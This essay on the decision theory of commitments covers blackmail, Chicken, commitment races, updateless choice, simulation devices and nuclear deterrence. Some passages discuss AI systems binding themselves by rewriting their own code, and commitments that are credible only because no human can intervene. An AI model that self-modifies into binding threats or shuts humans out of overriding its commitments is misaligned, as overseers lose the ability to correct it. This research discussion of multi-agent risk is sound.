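
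He compares this to arithmetic. Someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331 and bets on the result. Later, someone else checks whether 1,331 is prime, dividing it by 7 along the way. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet, even though it contains the calculation that the bet depended on. Carlsmith replied that he thinks of himself as the whole person, so the idea would probably still feel rather magical to him.

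Arbital's introduction mentions an observation by Gary Drescher, another writer on decision theory, that seems to give people control over a much more distant past. By raising your hand today, you settle whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising it. This is the idea behind the "effective precommitment" in Chris_Leong's wiki entry. But nobody a billion years ago was acting on a forecast about your hand. Such a fact can protect an agent from blackmail only if the blackmailer works it out before deciding whether to blackmail, which requires him to have modelled whatever part of the agent produces the agent's decision.

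In Retro Blackmail, the researcher may well have foreseen the agent's commitment. If the agent's way of making decisions is in the original program and hasn't changed, the researcher can study that program and reach the same answer as the agent about whether it should bind itself, even if the agent has read a million market reports since then. But suppose the researcher has a backup from Monday, and the agent decides to bind itself because of an argument about decision theory that it came across on Tuesday. The researcher would then have to foresee that the agent would come across the argument and find it convincing.

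It is also unclear how to estimate q when the researcher's model only roughly resembles the agent. If the researcher runs an exact copy, it is easy to work out what else would change with the output of an FDT agent's procedure. But Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of how to do this in general, and Soares has said elsewhere that the case of similar but non-identical programs is the part that remains open.

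A commenter on Soares's exchange with Carlsmith raised the case of a predictor that knows what each decision theory recommends but can't tell which theory a person will adopt. Someone still wavering between CDT and FDT then has no incentive to adopt a version of FDT that takes one box with this predictor.

In the virus example, the agent is no better off for having chosen to refuse. Suppose a risk-neutral researcher knows that the agent will pay if it settles on CDT and refuse if it settles on FDT. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that it will settle on CDT, he attacks, and the agent loses $100 million if it settled on CDT and $150 million if it settled on FDT. If he puts the chance at 50%, he doesn't attack, and the agent loses nothing either way.

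The agent's choice between the theories doesn't affect whether the researcher attacks, but what FDT recommends can. At 50%, he stays away only because he knows that FDT agents refuse to pay. If they paid, he would be certain of his money and would release the virus, so an FDT agent has a good reason to refuse. An agent that settles on CDT is also spared in this case, even though it would have paid. At 70%, the researcher attacks whatever FDT agents do, so FDT recommends paying.

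## A mayor and a crime boss: when the blackmailer commits too

The researcher with the old program bases his decision to attack on his forecast, so if he forecasts correctly, he won't attack a victim who is certain to refuse. In an example from an online forum, the blackmailer makes a commitment too. A newly elected mayor has many dark secrets, and plenty of people are planning to use them against her. She livestreams a session in which a hypnotist implants the suggestion never to give in to blackmail. In this world nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion, so the would-be blackmailers give up.

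The trick works so well that every new mayor starts doing it on the first day in office. Then voters elect a mayor the local crime boss has a lot of dirt on. On election night, he sends her a video of a hypnotist programming him to blackmail the new mayor even if she undergoes the usual hypnosis.

| What happens | Boss | Mayor |
|---|---|---|
| No blackmail | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmail, and the mayor pays | +20 | −10 |
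| Blackmail, and the mayor refuses | −1 | −100 |

Before the video, hypnosis would have kept the mayor's loss at zero. Now the boss will blackmail her whatever she does, and hypnosis would raise her loss from 10 to 100. She does better to cancel the appointment and pay. The boss would see her commitment and believe it, but he can no longer call off the blackmail in response.

She could make a rule of never opening videos from crime bosses, but the boss stays hypnotized whether or not she opens his. The rule protects her only if he knew about it beforehand and decided that being hypnotized wasn't worth the trouble.

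### Why cheap threats are hard to deter

The boss gains 20 times as much from a payment as he loses from a refusal, so his capitulation threshold is 1/(20 + 1), or just under 5%. Even without hypnosis, he would blackmail a mayor who had one chance in 20 of paying. If an unhypnotised mayor always pays, a livestream deters the boss only if he is more than 95% sure that the hypnosis is real. Parfit's robber needed to be only two-thirds sure about the drug.

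With these figures, the boss also has the advantage if neither knows whether the other has already seen a hypnotist. By keeping her appointment, the mayor saves 10 if the boss can still back off, and loses an extra 90 if he can't. So she should keep it only if the chance that he has already bound himself is below one in ten. The boss gains 20 by binding himself if he does it before she does, and loses 1 if he doesn't. So he should bind himself unless he is more than 95% sure that she was first.

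### When both act as if committed

Suppose the mayor watches the video and reasons that she should have committed to refusing even a hypnotised boss, because then he would have had no reason to hypnotise himself. So she refuses. But the boss can reason that he should have committed to ignoring commitments like hers. She can then commit to ignoring his commitment, and so on without end.

Which commitment is best depends on how the other side would react. If the boss will adjust to the mayor, her best commitment is to refuse, and if the mayor will adjust to the boss, his best commitment is to blackmail. If both make these commitments, they end up with −100 and −1. Updateless choice doesn't remove the difficulty, because the policy that looked best to the mayor beforehand depends on what she then believed about bosses.

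A commenter on the forum suggested writing the two as short programs, which can read each other. In a slightly simplified form:

| Boss's program | Mayor's program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail if the mayor would pay | Refuse if the boss checks my response first; otherwise pay | No blackmail |
| Blackmail | Refuse if the boss checks my response first; otherwise pay | Blackmail, and the mayor pays |
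| Blackmail | Refuse | Blackmail, and the mayor refuses |
| Run the mayor's program; blackmail if it pays | Run the boss's program; pay if it blackmails | Neither program ever halts |

The same mayor is safe from a boss who looks at her program, but she pays a boss who doesn't. If we swap the labels, any argument that a fixed victim beats a flexible blackmailer becomes an argument that a fixed blackmailer beats a flexible victim. Both "no blackmail, and she would refuse" and "blackmail, and she pays" are equilibria, and the structure of the game doesn't determine which one the players reach. The commenter tentatively guessed that two very advanced agents would compromise, but found it hard to say what the compromise could be when only one of them can blackmail the other.

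### The baron and the countess

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* sets out a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. A baron has had an affair with a countess and considers blackmailing her over it. If he reveals it, they each lose 100. He wants 10 for his silence.

The baron chooses a rule for responding to the mayor. He can always keep quiet, always tell everyone, tell only if she pays, or tell only if she doesn't. For each rule, he assumes that she knows he has adopted it and responds as well as she can. She pays only under the last rule, which earns him 10. The others earn him 0, −100 and 0, respectively. So he blackmails her, and she pays.

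Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron works out how the countess would respond to each rule he might adopt, while she takes his rule as a fact. Two agents can't have this vantage over each other. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has it over the person choosing the boxes. Armstrong adds that the countess's brother, an archduke, could have it over the baron, and could threaten to shoot him if he blackmails her or talks.

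The model doesn't explain why the baron should have the advantage. A commenter familiar with the workshop pointed out that the model shows only that a countess designed this way will pay. She could also decide not to pay, whatever the baron does. If she does, he goes through his four rules and finds that he can't do better than keep quiet.

Armstrong also says the baron could threaten to burn down his own palace and boil himself in tar, because she will pay and he will never have to do it. This is true only if he is certain she will pay. His threshold is already 100/110, or about 91%, and each further harm he threatens to do to himself raises it toward 100%.

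### Does a commitment have a date?

A reader asked what would stop the countess from having already committed never to pay. One commenter answered that whoever commits first wins. Once the baron has committed, the countess expects him to carry out the threat, so committing after that doesn't help her.

Vladimir Nesov replied that no commitment comes "first". He argued that how the countess would respond to a threat is a fixed fact about her strategy, even if she has never thought about it. She can't change when that fact becomes true, but she can choose when to reveal it. A third commenter said that committing first is equivalent to acting as if already committed in the present case, while committing too late means acting that way only in future cases.

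The hypnotist example fits the view that the first to commit wins, because the boss's session really changes what he will do and the mayor hears of it while she can still choose. But the order matters only because of what each of them knows. If the boss had seen his hypnotist on Monday and the mayor had seen hers on Tuesday, before she received his video, he would have committed first and both would have lost.

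Nesov is right about a countess whose program the baron can read, because the program already contains her response to his threat. But people change more than this example suggests. A commenter objected that he might only be considering a strategy at one moment, and lose his nerve if tested then, but be fully committed five minutes later. Nesov accepted that what someone would do at ten o'clock and what they would do at eleven are separate facts. So a baron who studied the countess at ten still has to predict what she will decide by eleven.

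The third view explains how a late resolution can still help. A mayor who pays this boss and then swears never to pay again may keep the next one away. The view is also right that a mayor who refuses now behaves just like one who committed years ago. But she gets the same protection only if the boss foresaw her refusal before he went to the hypnotist, and otherwise she loses 100.

### What it costs to blackmail people who refuse

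The two commitments don't seem equally reasonable. When the mayor's commitment works, nobody threatens her and she loses nothing, whereas the boss loses 1 every time he meets a mayor who refuses anyway. In another forum discussion, someone announced a commitment to decide whether to blackmail people regardless of how each would respond. Someone replied that this was a defective algorithm that wouldn't achieve its goal.

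That is correct if the commitment doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Suppose a blackmailer can tell who will refuse, and that a fraction f of his targets will. If he approaches only the others, he earns 20(1 − f) per target. If he blackmails everyone, he earns f less. But he might blackmail everyone in order to convince people that refusing won't protect them. If this reduces the fraction who refuse to f′, he earns 20(1 − f′) − f′, which is an improvement when

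f′ < 20f/21.

So he only has to change the minds of slightly more than one refuser in 21. In general, a blackmailer has to win over more than C/(G + C) of the refusers, the same fraction as his capitulation threshold. One with the baron's payoffs would have to win over more than ten in every 11. The losses from meeting refusers are therefore good protection against threats that hurt the blackmailer a lot to carry out, but hardly any protection against threats that hurt him little. When a committed boss meets a committed mayor, her loss is a hundred times his.

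*Game theory of nuclear prisoner's dilemma on nuking rocks* makes a similar point about a rock that stands for an agent with a fixed strategy. Although nobody gains anything directly by nuking a rock, a threatener might think it worth an occasional wasted bomb to show his other victims that turning into rocks won't save them.

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a more selective policy for the countess. She would give in only to people who would blackmail her whatever she did, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. The crime boss fails this test because he sent the mayor a video of someone making him that way. If he had foreseen that the mayor would apply this test, he would have stayed at home, or hidden the session and pretended he had always been like this.

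It makes sense to step aside for a falling boulder, since boulders don't fall more often on people who step aside. A blackmailer therefore has an incentive to look as if the threat would come whether or not the mayor was likely to give in, and the mayor has to judge whether that is true. Similarly, *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* argues that a rule of not responding to blackmail relies mostly on our intuitions about which cases count as blackmail and which as trade.

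### Making the regress stop

The two programs that run each other forever need a way to stop. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a solution Oesterheld had proposed for the prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Two such programs eventually halt, and both cooperate.

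The result of the blackmail game depends on whose program sometimes acts without simulating the other. If only the mayor's does, and it then refuses, every chain of simulations ends in a refusal, so the boss stays away. If only the boss's does, and it then blackmails, every chain ends in blackmail and the mayor pays. If both do so with the same small probability ε, each chain is about equally likely to end either way. The real boss and the real mayor run separate chains, so about a quarter of the time he blackmails her and she refuses. Each can make their preferred ending more likely by raising their own ε, but at ε = 1 their program never simulates and is a fixed program again.

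Programs can also use proofs to decide whether to cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Two FairBots can therefore prove that they will both cooperate, without running each other.

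But under Löb's theorem, either side can win in a case of blackmail, depending on which proofs they act on. Suppose the boss blackmails the mayor if and only if he can prove that she will pay, and she pays if and only if she can prove that he will blackmail her. By the theorem, he blackmails her and she pays. If instead he stays away if and only if he can prove that she would refuse, and she refuses if and only if she can prove that he will stay away, then by the same theorem he stays away.

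Kovařík and colleagues propose a device that shows both agents a joint simulation of their encounter. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on, but at each level there is a chance of, say, 1% that the device goes no deeper. The lowest pair acts first, and each pair above sees everything that happened below it. Only the choices of the real pair at the top take effect in the real world. When an agent has to act, it should think there is a 99% chance that it is in a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game over and over, with a 99% chance of another round each time. The setup doesn't rely on any controversial decision theory, because an agent's choice can causally affect what the agents above it do.

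So even a CDT mayor may have a reason to refuse. Suppose the bosses above her will blackmail if they see her pay, but not if they see her refuse. If she pays, the real mayor loses 10 whichever level she is on. If she refuses, the real mayor loses 100 only if she is the real mayor herself, which has a 1% chance, so the average loss is 1. But the boss can reason in the same way. He loses only 0.01 on average by blackmailing a mayor who refuses, and he expects to gain almost 20 if his persistence convinces the mayors above to pay.

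The device ends the regress but doesn't settle who gives way. Folk theorems for repeated games show that a great many outcomes can be equilibria if another round is likely enough. With the mayor's payoffs, these include her almost never paying and her almost always paying. Kovařík and colleagues give a similar example of extortion in the prisoner's dilemma. One agent could insist that it defects and the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect from then on if the other refuses.

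They expect people to use such a device only when everyone gains from it, because each side would have to hand over its decision to an agent that the device can simulate. The boss and the mayor would never agree to that, because if the boss would otherwise leave the mayor alone, he can gain only at her expense, and if the mayor would otherwise pay, she can gain only at his.

### When only one side can simulate

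An earlier paper, *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and then makes the best response. If somebody subsidises the simulation, the simulator always uses it, and the other player is in effect the first to commit. In several games of threat and confrontation, this eliminates the equilibrium that favours the simulator. A boss who simulates the mayor finds that she will refuse and leaves her alone, so he might have done better if he couldn't simulate her.

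If simulation costs even a little, both equilibria in the mayor's game remain, because a boss who is already sure whether the mayor will pay won't spend money to check. The model also assumes that the simulator never carries out a threat that would hurt him, whereas the crime boss went to the hypnotist so that he would.

Simulation can also create new dangers. In one of the paper's examples, two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100. One of them would keep her profits in an account with a four-letter password. Her partner wouldn't normally try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send him to jail. But if he can easily simulate her choosing the password, he can steal the money. She foresees this and turns down the partnership, so neither of them earns the 100.

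A blackmailer can also use a simulation as a hostage. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined a threat to torture a duplicate of Dr. Evil unless the duplicate surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate, so he has a reason to surrender. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, this doesn't work on an agent that cares only about the real world, even if the agent is in a simulation. A mayor with those preferences would ignore a threat to torture her copies, but she would still have to worry about what the boss could learn by watching them.

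## Chicken: when the opponent commits first

The crime boss could threaten the mayor, but she had nothing to threaten him with. In the game of Chicken, both players have the same options, and each would like to be the one who commits. Two drivers, Alice and Bob, head straight at each other, and each can yield or go straight. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob yields | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
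| Alice yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Alice goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If Bob throws his steering wheel out of the window where Alice can see it, she has to choose between yielding, for −1, and crashing, for −10, so she yields. If Bob would otherwise have yielded, he gains 2 when this works and loses 9 when it doesn't. He should therefore throw the wheel away if he thinks the chance that Alice will yield is above his capitulation threshold of 9/11, or about 82%.

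### The race to commit

Alice can do the same to Bob if she is quicker. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can turn into a race among agents who consider only the expected consequences of their choices, not how they came to face those choices. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a lot of reputation to lose. Whoever commits first among them largely controls what the others do.

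They would all benefit from thinking for longer and learning more about each other before committing, but any that waits may find that another has already committed. Suppose Bob can't see whether Alice still has her wheel, and expects to yield if he waits, which gets him −1. Throwing his wheel away gets him 1 if she still has hers and −10 if she doesn't. So he should throw it away if he thinks the chance that she has already thrown hers away is below 2/11, or about 18%. If both drivers think this chance is 10%, both throw their wheels away and crash.

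Kokotajlo is mainly worried about AI systems, which might be able to commit themselves just by altering their own code. In one example, two such systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. When they meet years later, they turn out to define bullying differently. One counts anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution as a bully. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

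These rules often agree, but they differ if the two are dividing $10 and one of them has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each of them $5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that person $3.33 and the other $6.67. If each insists on the rule that favours them, their demands total $11.67, and each regards the other as a bully.

Commitments can conflict even when neither player is trying to bully the other. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) examines games in which one player (the sender) has information, the other (the receiver) acts on it, and either can commit to making payments. When both commit at the same time, the resulting equilibrium can be worse overall than every equilibrium of the game without commitments. An efficient outcome is always possible if the receiver commits first, but not always if the sender does.

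*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that rational agents have no reason to hurry, provided they meet two deadlines. An agent has to settle its policy before it learns the others' commitments by simulating them, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for anyone else to simulate. The first deadline may come sooner than the essay suggests, because Alice doesn't need a full simulation of Bob to conclude that he will probably go straight. A few minutes' thought about his incentives might be enough. According to the essay, the hasty agents who win in thought experiments are also often so simple that merely thinking about them reveals what they will do. This makes it hard to commit before learning their choice.

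Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but once made a commitment too early. Soon after learning about updateless choice, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that the resolution couldn't be binding.

### First by the clock and first in reasoning

Kokotajlo explains that each agent in a commitment race learns about the others on its own timeline, and at every point gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can therefore commit "first" without being first by the clock.

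Suppose Bob studies Alice on Monday, while she is still undecided. He predicts that she will eventually ask herself what he is going to do, conclude that he has committed, and yield, so he commits. He could even wait until Wednesday to throw his steering wheel away. If Alice decides on Tuesday that she will yield to someone like Bob, she decides before he commits, but she is still yielding to his commitment.

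The predictor can also move first. In a version of Chicken from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), Alice moves after seeing what a perfect predictor did. If her policy is to yield whenever he goes straight, he goes straight, but if her policy is to go straight regardless, he foresees this and yields. Although he moves first, he is responding to her policy, much as a blackmailer does when he reads his victim's program.

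So Alice can't tell who was first by looking at the wheel on the road. Bob may have thrown it away because he expected her to yield, or he may do this with every opponent. Refusing to yield could have deterred him only in the first case, and only if he had foreseen it.

### When never yielding is a good policy

Consider all the drivers who would commit against Alice if she were known to yield. A share s of them would hold back if they foresaw a refusal, and the rest commit regardless. If Alice always yields, she gets −1 every time. If she never yields, she gets 1 from each driver who holds back and −10 from each of the others. Never yielding is better when

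s − 10(1 − s) > −1, or s > 9/11.

If 90% of drivers would hold back, Alice averages −0.1 by never yielding, which is better than the −1 she gets by yielding. If only 80% would, she averages −1.2 and does better by yielding. The break-even fraction is the same as Bob's capitulation threshold because the game is symmetrical. Compared with yielding, never yielding leaves her 2 better off against a driver who holds back and 9 worse off against one who doesn't.

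Drivers who are willing to hold back do so only if they foresee her refusal to yield. If they foresee it with probability q, the share of drivers who hold back is s × q. When q is 0.9, never yielding is the better policy only if s is above about 0.91. When q is 0.8, it is the worse policy even if no driver would commit regardless of what they foresee.

Some drivers commit regardless of what Alice would do. One may have broken steering, another may enjoy crashing, and a third may have thrown his wheel away in front of a hundred people without studying any of them. Refusing to yield to the third might teach him a lesson, but it can't protect Alice from his decision, which didn't depend on her. If she never yields and all other drivers foresee this, the only committed drivers she meets are those who commit regardless, and she crashes into all of them.

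Alice can reduce the damage by sometimes giving in, as Samin suggests for threats. If she yields to committed drivers with probability 0.8, a driver who commits averages 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so he does better to yield and lose 1. When she meets someone who has committed regardless, she averages −2.8 instead of −10. This policy beats always yielding if s is above about 0.47, well below the 9/11 required if she never yields. As with threats, the policy depends on Bob knowing the probability but not her actual choice.

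### Does updateless choice end the race?

If an updateless Alice settled on going straight before she saw Bob's wheel on the road, she still goes straight, and Bob gains nothing by committing. Some people conclude that updateless choice removes the race to commit first, because agents who don't reward others for committing against them give nobody a reason to hurry. On this view, a race can start only between agents who react foolishly to an opponent who seems to have committed.

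Soto (2024) replies in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updateless choice moves the problem into the agent's starting beliefs, or prior. Suppose Alice and Bob are both updateless, and each has a prior that 90% of opponents will hold back. Each calculates that they should never yield, so they crash. If Bob's prior had been 70%, he would have expected −2.3 from never yielding, so he would have yielded. Both can reason correctly from their priors and still get −10 because those priors are incompatible.

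Soto sees a trade-off between learning and strategic firmness. If Alice lets her choice depend on what she learns about Bob, she can avoid crashing into a driver who would never have yielded. But if Bob knows she will do this, he can exploit it by committing not to yield. If her choice doesn't depend on Bob, he can't manipulate her, but she may hold firm against a driver who won't yield. Soto argues that no single rule about which information to respond to is right for all agents regardless of their beliefs, and that agents have to decide this before they know whether responding will help them.

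In a comment on Soto's essay, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it reacts to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted this and said that the trade-off is about which facts an agent's actions should depend on, not which facts it should learn. That seems right. Alice can look at the road as carefully as she likes, but her policy still has to include a response to a missing steering wheel, and that response is only as good as her beliefs were when she chose it.

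Soto and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether very intelligent agents would coordinate. According to Soto, Yudkowsky expects them to be clever enough to avoid commitment races. Soto thinks some problems don't get easier as everyone becomes cleverer. A better Go player finds it easier to beat a given human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. More intelligent drivers can find better ways to avoid a crash, but also better ways to trick each other into yielding.

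Another commenter proposed a compromise, in which an agent responds to the results of its own calculations but remains updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto answered that the line between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that other agents might still exploit what the agent calculates. For example, if Alice works out from Bob's program that he will go straight, and she responds to that result, she may decide to swerve before she sees the road, which lets Bob win.

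### Changing one's mind about the starting beliefs

A prior may also leave out an important possibility. Macé and colleagues suppose that Alice has heard only of the normal predictor, who yields if he foresees that she will go straight. She has never thought of what they call a crazy predictor, who goes straight whatever she does. (He might not be irrational, since he could have unusual preferences or have committed himself to a principle of fairness that she hasn't heard of.) So she plans to go straight in all circumstances.

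Alice then sees the predictor go straight, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy. A "closed-minded" updateless agent ignores this discovery and keeps to its plan. An "open-minded" one asks what probability it should have given this possibility at the start, had it thought of it, and adopts the available policy that would then have been best. In Macé and colleagues' game, where winning is worth 0, Alice should yield if that probability is above 1/10. If winning is worth 1, as in the table above, the threshold is 2/11.

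If she decides that she should have put the chance at one-half, she yields. But a normal predictor can foresee this, so he goes straight to make her think of the crazy one. Macé and colleagues accept that he is exploiting her open-mindedness, but they think being open-minded is usually still better for her. With the payoffs in the table, if half of all predictors really are crazy, she gets −1 by being open-minded and averages −4.5 by being closed-minded.

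But if only one in 20 opponents is crazy, a closed-minded Alice averages 0.45, while an open-minded Alice who still thinks half are crazy gets −1. So open-mindedness helps only if her second set of beliefs is more accurate than her first. An adversary also has a strong incentive to choose what she thinks of next.

Critics object that an agent who can revoke a commitment has made a weaker commitment, and that a normal opponent will take advantage of this. Macé and colleagues consider a version that revises its plan only when doing so wouldn't make it exploitable. In this game, that version never yields, so it crashes into every crazy predictor it meets. They reject it because it puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. But they acknowledge that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, for example because other agents find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate.

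Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, gives another reason for revising a prior, which is that a strictly updateless agent may never learn. In the example, an agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to live on Earth or in a world ruled by lizards. The lizards give large rewards to anyone whose policy is to act like an ordinary agent that updates on what it sees. The agent turns out to live on Earth, but it keeps following the policy the lizards reward, because it still judges that policy by its original beliefs, which gave the lizard world a probability of one half. Any agent that starts with a broad range of hypotheses will probably include some that distort its behavior in the same way.

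In the essay's dialogue, a critic argues that the agent has a good reason, by its own standards, to obey the lizards. The critic adds that an agent who does update would want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answers that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would want to stay as it is either, and that an agent with a broad prior could notice that it has trouble learning and rewrite itself. People are also unsure which prior they ought to have, so Demski thinks they should correct their prior as they learn more about it, but hasn't found a precise rule for when to update.

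### Making one commitment depend on another

Alice and Bob could avoid the crash without settling any of this if each made a commitment that depended on the other's. For example, Alice could sign a pledge to yield if Bob signs the same pledge, and to go straight if he doesn't. Bob then gets 0 if he signs, because both yield, and −1 at best if he doesn't.

Commitments that refer to each other can easily become circular, like the mayor's and the boss's programs that never halt. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) present a model of conditional commitments that avoids this. They prove that in any two-player game, such commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. The players can still play the original game without committing.

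In Chicken, a driver can guarantee at least −1 by yielding, so the theorem covers the outcome in which both yield and those in which Alice or Bob wins. Conditional commitments let the drivers avoid the crash but don't determine who gives way, so the drivers could still fight over which commitment to sign.

Each driver must also be able to check what the other has signed. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out that such schemes require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), commitments based on source code can fail if the other side can't inspect all of the code, or if somebody changes it after inspection. Lin and colleagues mention experiments in which language models played games while reading each other's programs, sometimes cooperating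 and sometimes deceiving each other.

Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement that doesn't require anyone to reveal a strategy. Each agent proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to accept the whole set. If everyone accepts, the environment enforces the proposed actions, and if anyone refuses, they all act freely. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents trained by trial and error under these rules learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, while agents that learned independently without them ended up betraying each other.

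Zhu and colleagues also tested a repeated game in which no single-round agreement could help both players, because one could gain in a round only if the other lost. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, with one gaining 2 and the other losing 1 in each round. Drivers who met regularly could also take turns. But the environment in the study enforces agreements and prevents players from making commitments outside them. In Chicken, Bob can't accept a proposal to yield if he has already thrown his wheel away.

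### A delay before commitments bind

A proposal called the boomerang protocol tries to solve that problem by giving the drivers time to withdraw their commitments. Everyone makes commitments on a shared public register, and no commitment binds until a fixed period has passed. Suppose the period is a minute. One second into the game, Alice commits to going straight. Bob hasn't seen this and makes the same commitment a second later. Without the delay, they would now be certain to crash.

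Before the minute is up, each driver sends the register a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it. Only the driver who committed later may make the decision conditional on the other's. Bob committed later, so he can write that he withdraws his commitment if Alice keeps hers. Alice writes that she is keeping hers. When they open the decisions, Alice goes straight and Bob yields, so he loses 1 instead of 10.

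Bob could insist on going straight, hoping to scare Alice into withdrawing. But if she keeps her commitment with probability k, insisting gives him an average payoff of 1 − 11k, while the conditional decision gives him 1 − 2k. The conditional decision is therefore better whenever k is above zero, unless his insistence can influence what she writes.

The decisions must be secret, because otherwise the drivers would race to announce that they were keeping their commitments. Under the protocol, anyone who learns a driver's decision early can cancel that driver's commitment, so Alice would be unwise to tell Bob what she has written. She might avoid this restriction by hiring a trustworthy agent to seal and submit the decision for her without revealing the proof. The protocol still rewards whoever commits first, although committing second is much less dangerous.

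The hardest requirement to meet is that everyone uses the register. If Bob can bind himself just as firmly somewhere else, he has no reason to accept a delay. The protocol might work if most people already used the register and penalised those who didn't, but somebody would have to persuade them to start. The protocol also can't help against an attack that ends before the delay does.

Even a delay that everyone accepts is useful only if the people involved reconsider. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, recall that an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. They also note that some commitments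 are credible only because no human can intervene. A driver who wants to win therefore has a reason to avoid the delay.

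## Nuclear retaliation: a commitment that falls due after the first strike

A country's only protection against a nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. Its adversary predicts whether the country would carry out that threat, and attacks if it expects it not to. Once the attack begins, the country may have only minutes to respond, and it can't stop the attack by giving in, because the adversary hasn't demanded anything.

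In the threat game's terms, a commitment to retaliate is a counter-threat without a demand. Suppose a first strike would gain the attacker 20 and retaliation would take away 200. The attacker then does better not to strike if it puts the chance of retaliation above one in ten. But retaliating after the strike can't bring back the dead, so the attacker may think the chance is close to zero.

### An intention nobody wants to carry out

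*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a country, N, that believes only a sincere threat will deter its rival, since leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. N also knows that retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and the extra fallout might destroy the human race.

Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. To prevent a terrible injustice, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if attacked, and the intention would very likely succeed. The threatened harm is about as great as the harm prevented, or smaller. If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka expects few real cases to fit, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working.

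When a case does fit, three odd conclusions follow. First, it is right for the defender to form an intention to do something wrong, because the intention will probably prevent a catastrophe, in which case the defender never has to act on it. Second, a rational and good person can't form this intention, because such a person intends only what they think they have good reason to do. Third, a good person therefore ought to try to become worse, perhaps through re-education that leaves them vengeful. Kavka compares this to a lazy student who enrols at a fine college in the hope of picking up the other students' habits. A leader who is already vengeful may have a duty not to reform.

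The philosopher Anthony Kenny argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* that if a government says nuclear war would be madness and also threatens to wage it, its adversary must conclude that the government is either mad or bluffing. Kenny asks how such a threat could give the adversary a reason to hold back. Madness could provide a reason, as in the example of the drugged householder and the robber, but a bluff that the adversary has seen through could not.

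Kavka mentions that a defender can make the threat believable without changing its own mind by handing control of the weapons to people who badly want revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If it has neither, it has to become someone who would retaliate.

Kavka (1983) removes the adversary and the moral question in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner reads your intention at midnight, and if you have won the money, it is in your account by ten in the morning. You are free to change your mind after that.

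You would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin, so it is hard at midnight to intend to drink it. Planning to change your mind in the morning doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

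Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or signing a contract that would give everything you own to your least favorite political party. Either would work, because it would bind you before the scan and give you an excellent reason to drink. The billionaire's contract therefore forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis. A country is under no such contract, so N can look for an arrangement that would give it a similarly strong reason to retaliate.

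In another respect, the scanner is easier to satisfy than a nuclear attacker, because it detects only the intention. Someone who sincerely intends at midnight to drink the toxin but changes their mind at noon keeps the million. But the attacker cares about what N's president will do after the strike. If it foresees that she will find retaliation pointless then, her earlier sincere intention to retaliate won't protect N.

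### Does a good intention make the act rational?

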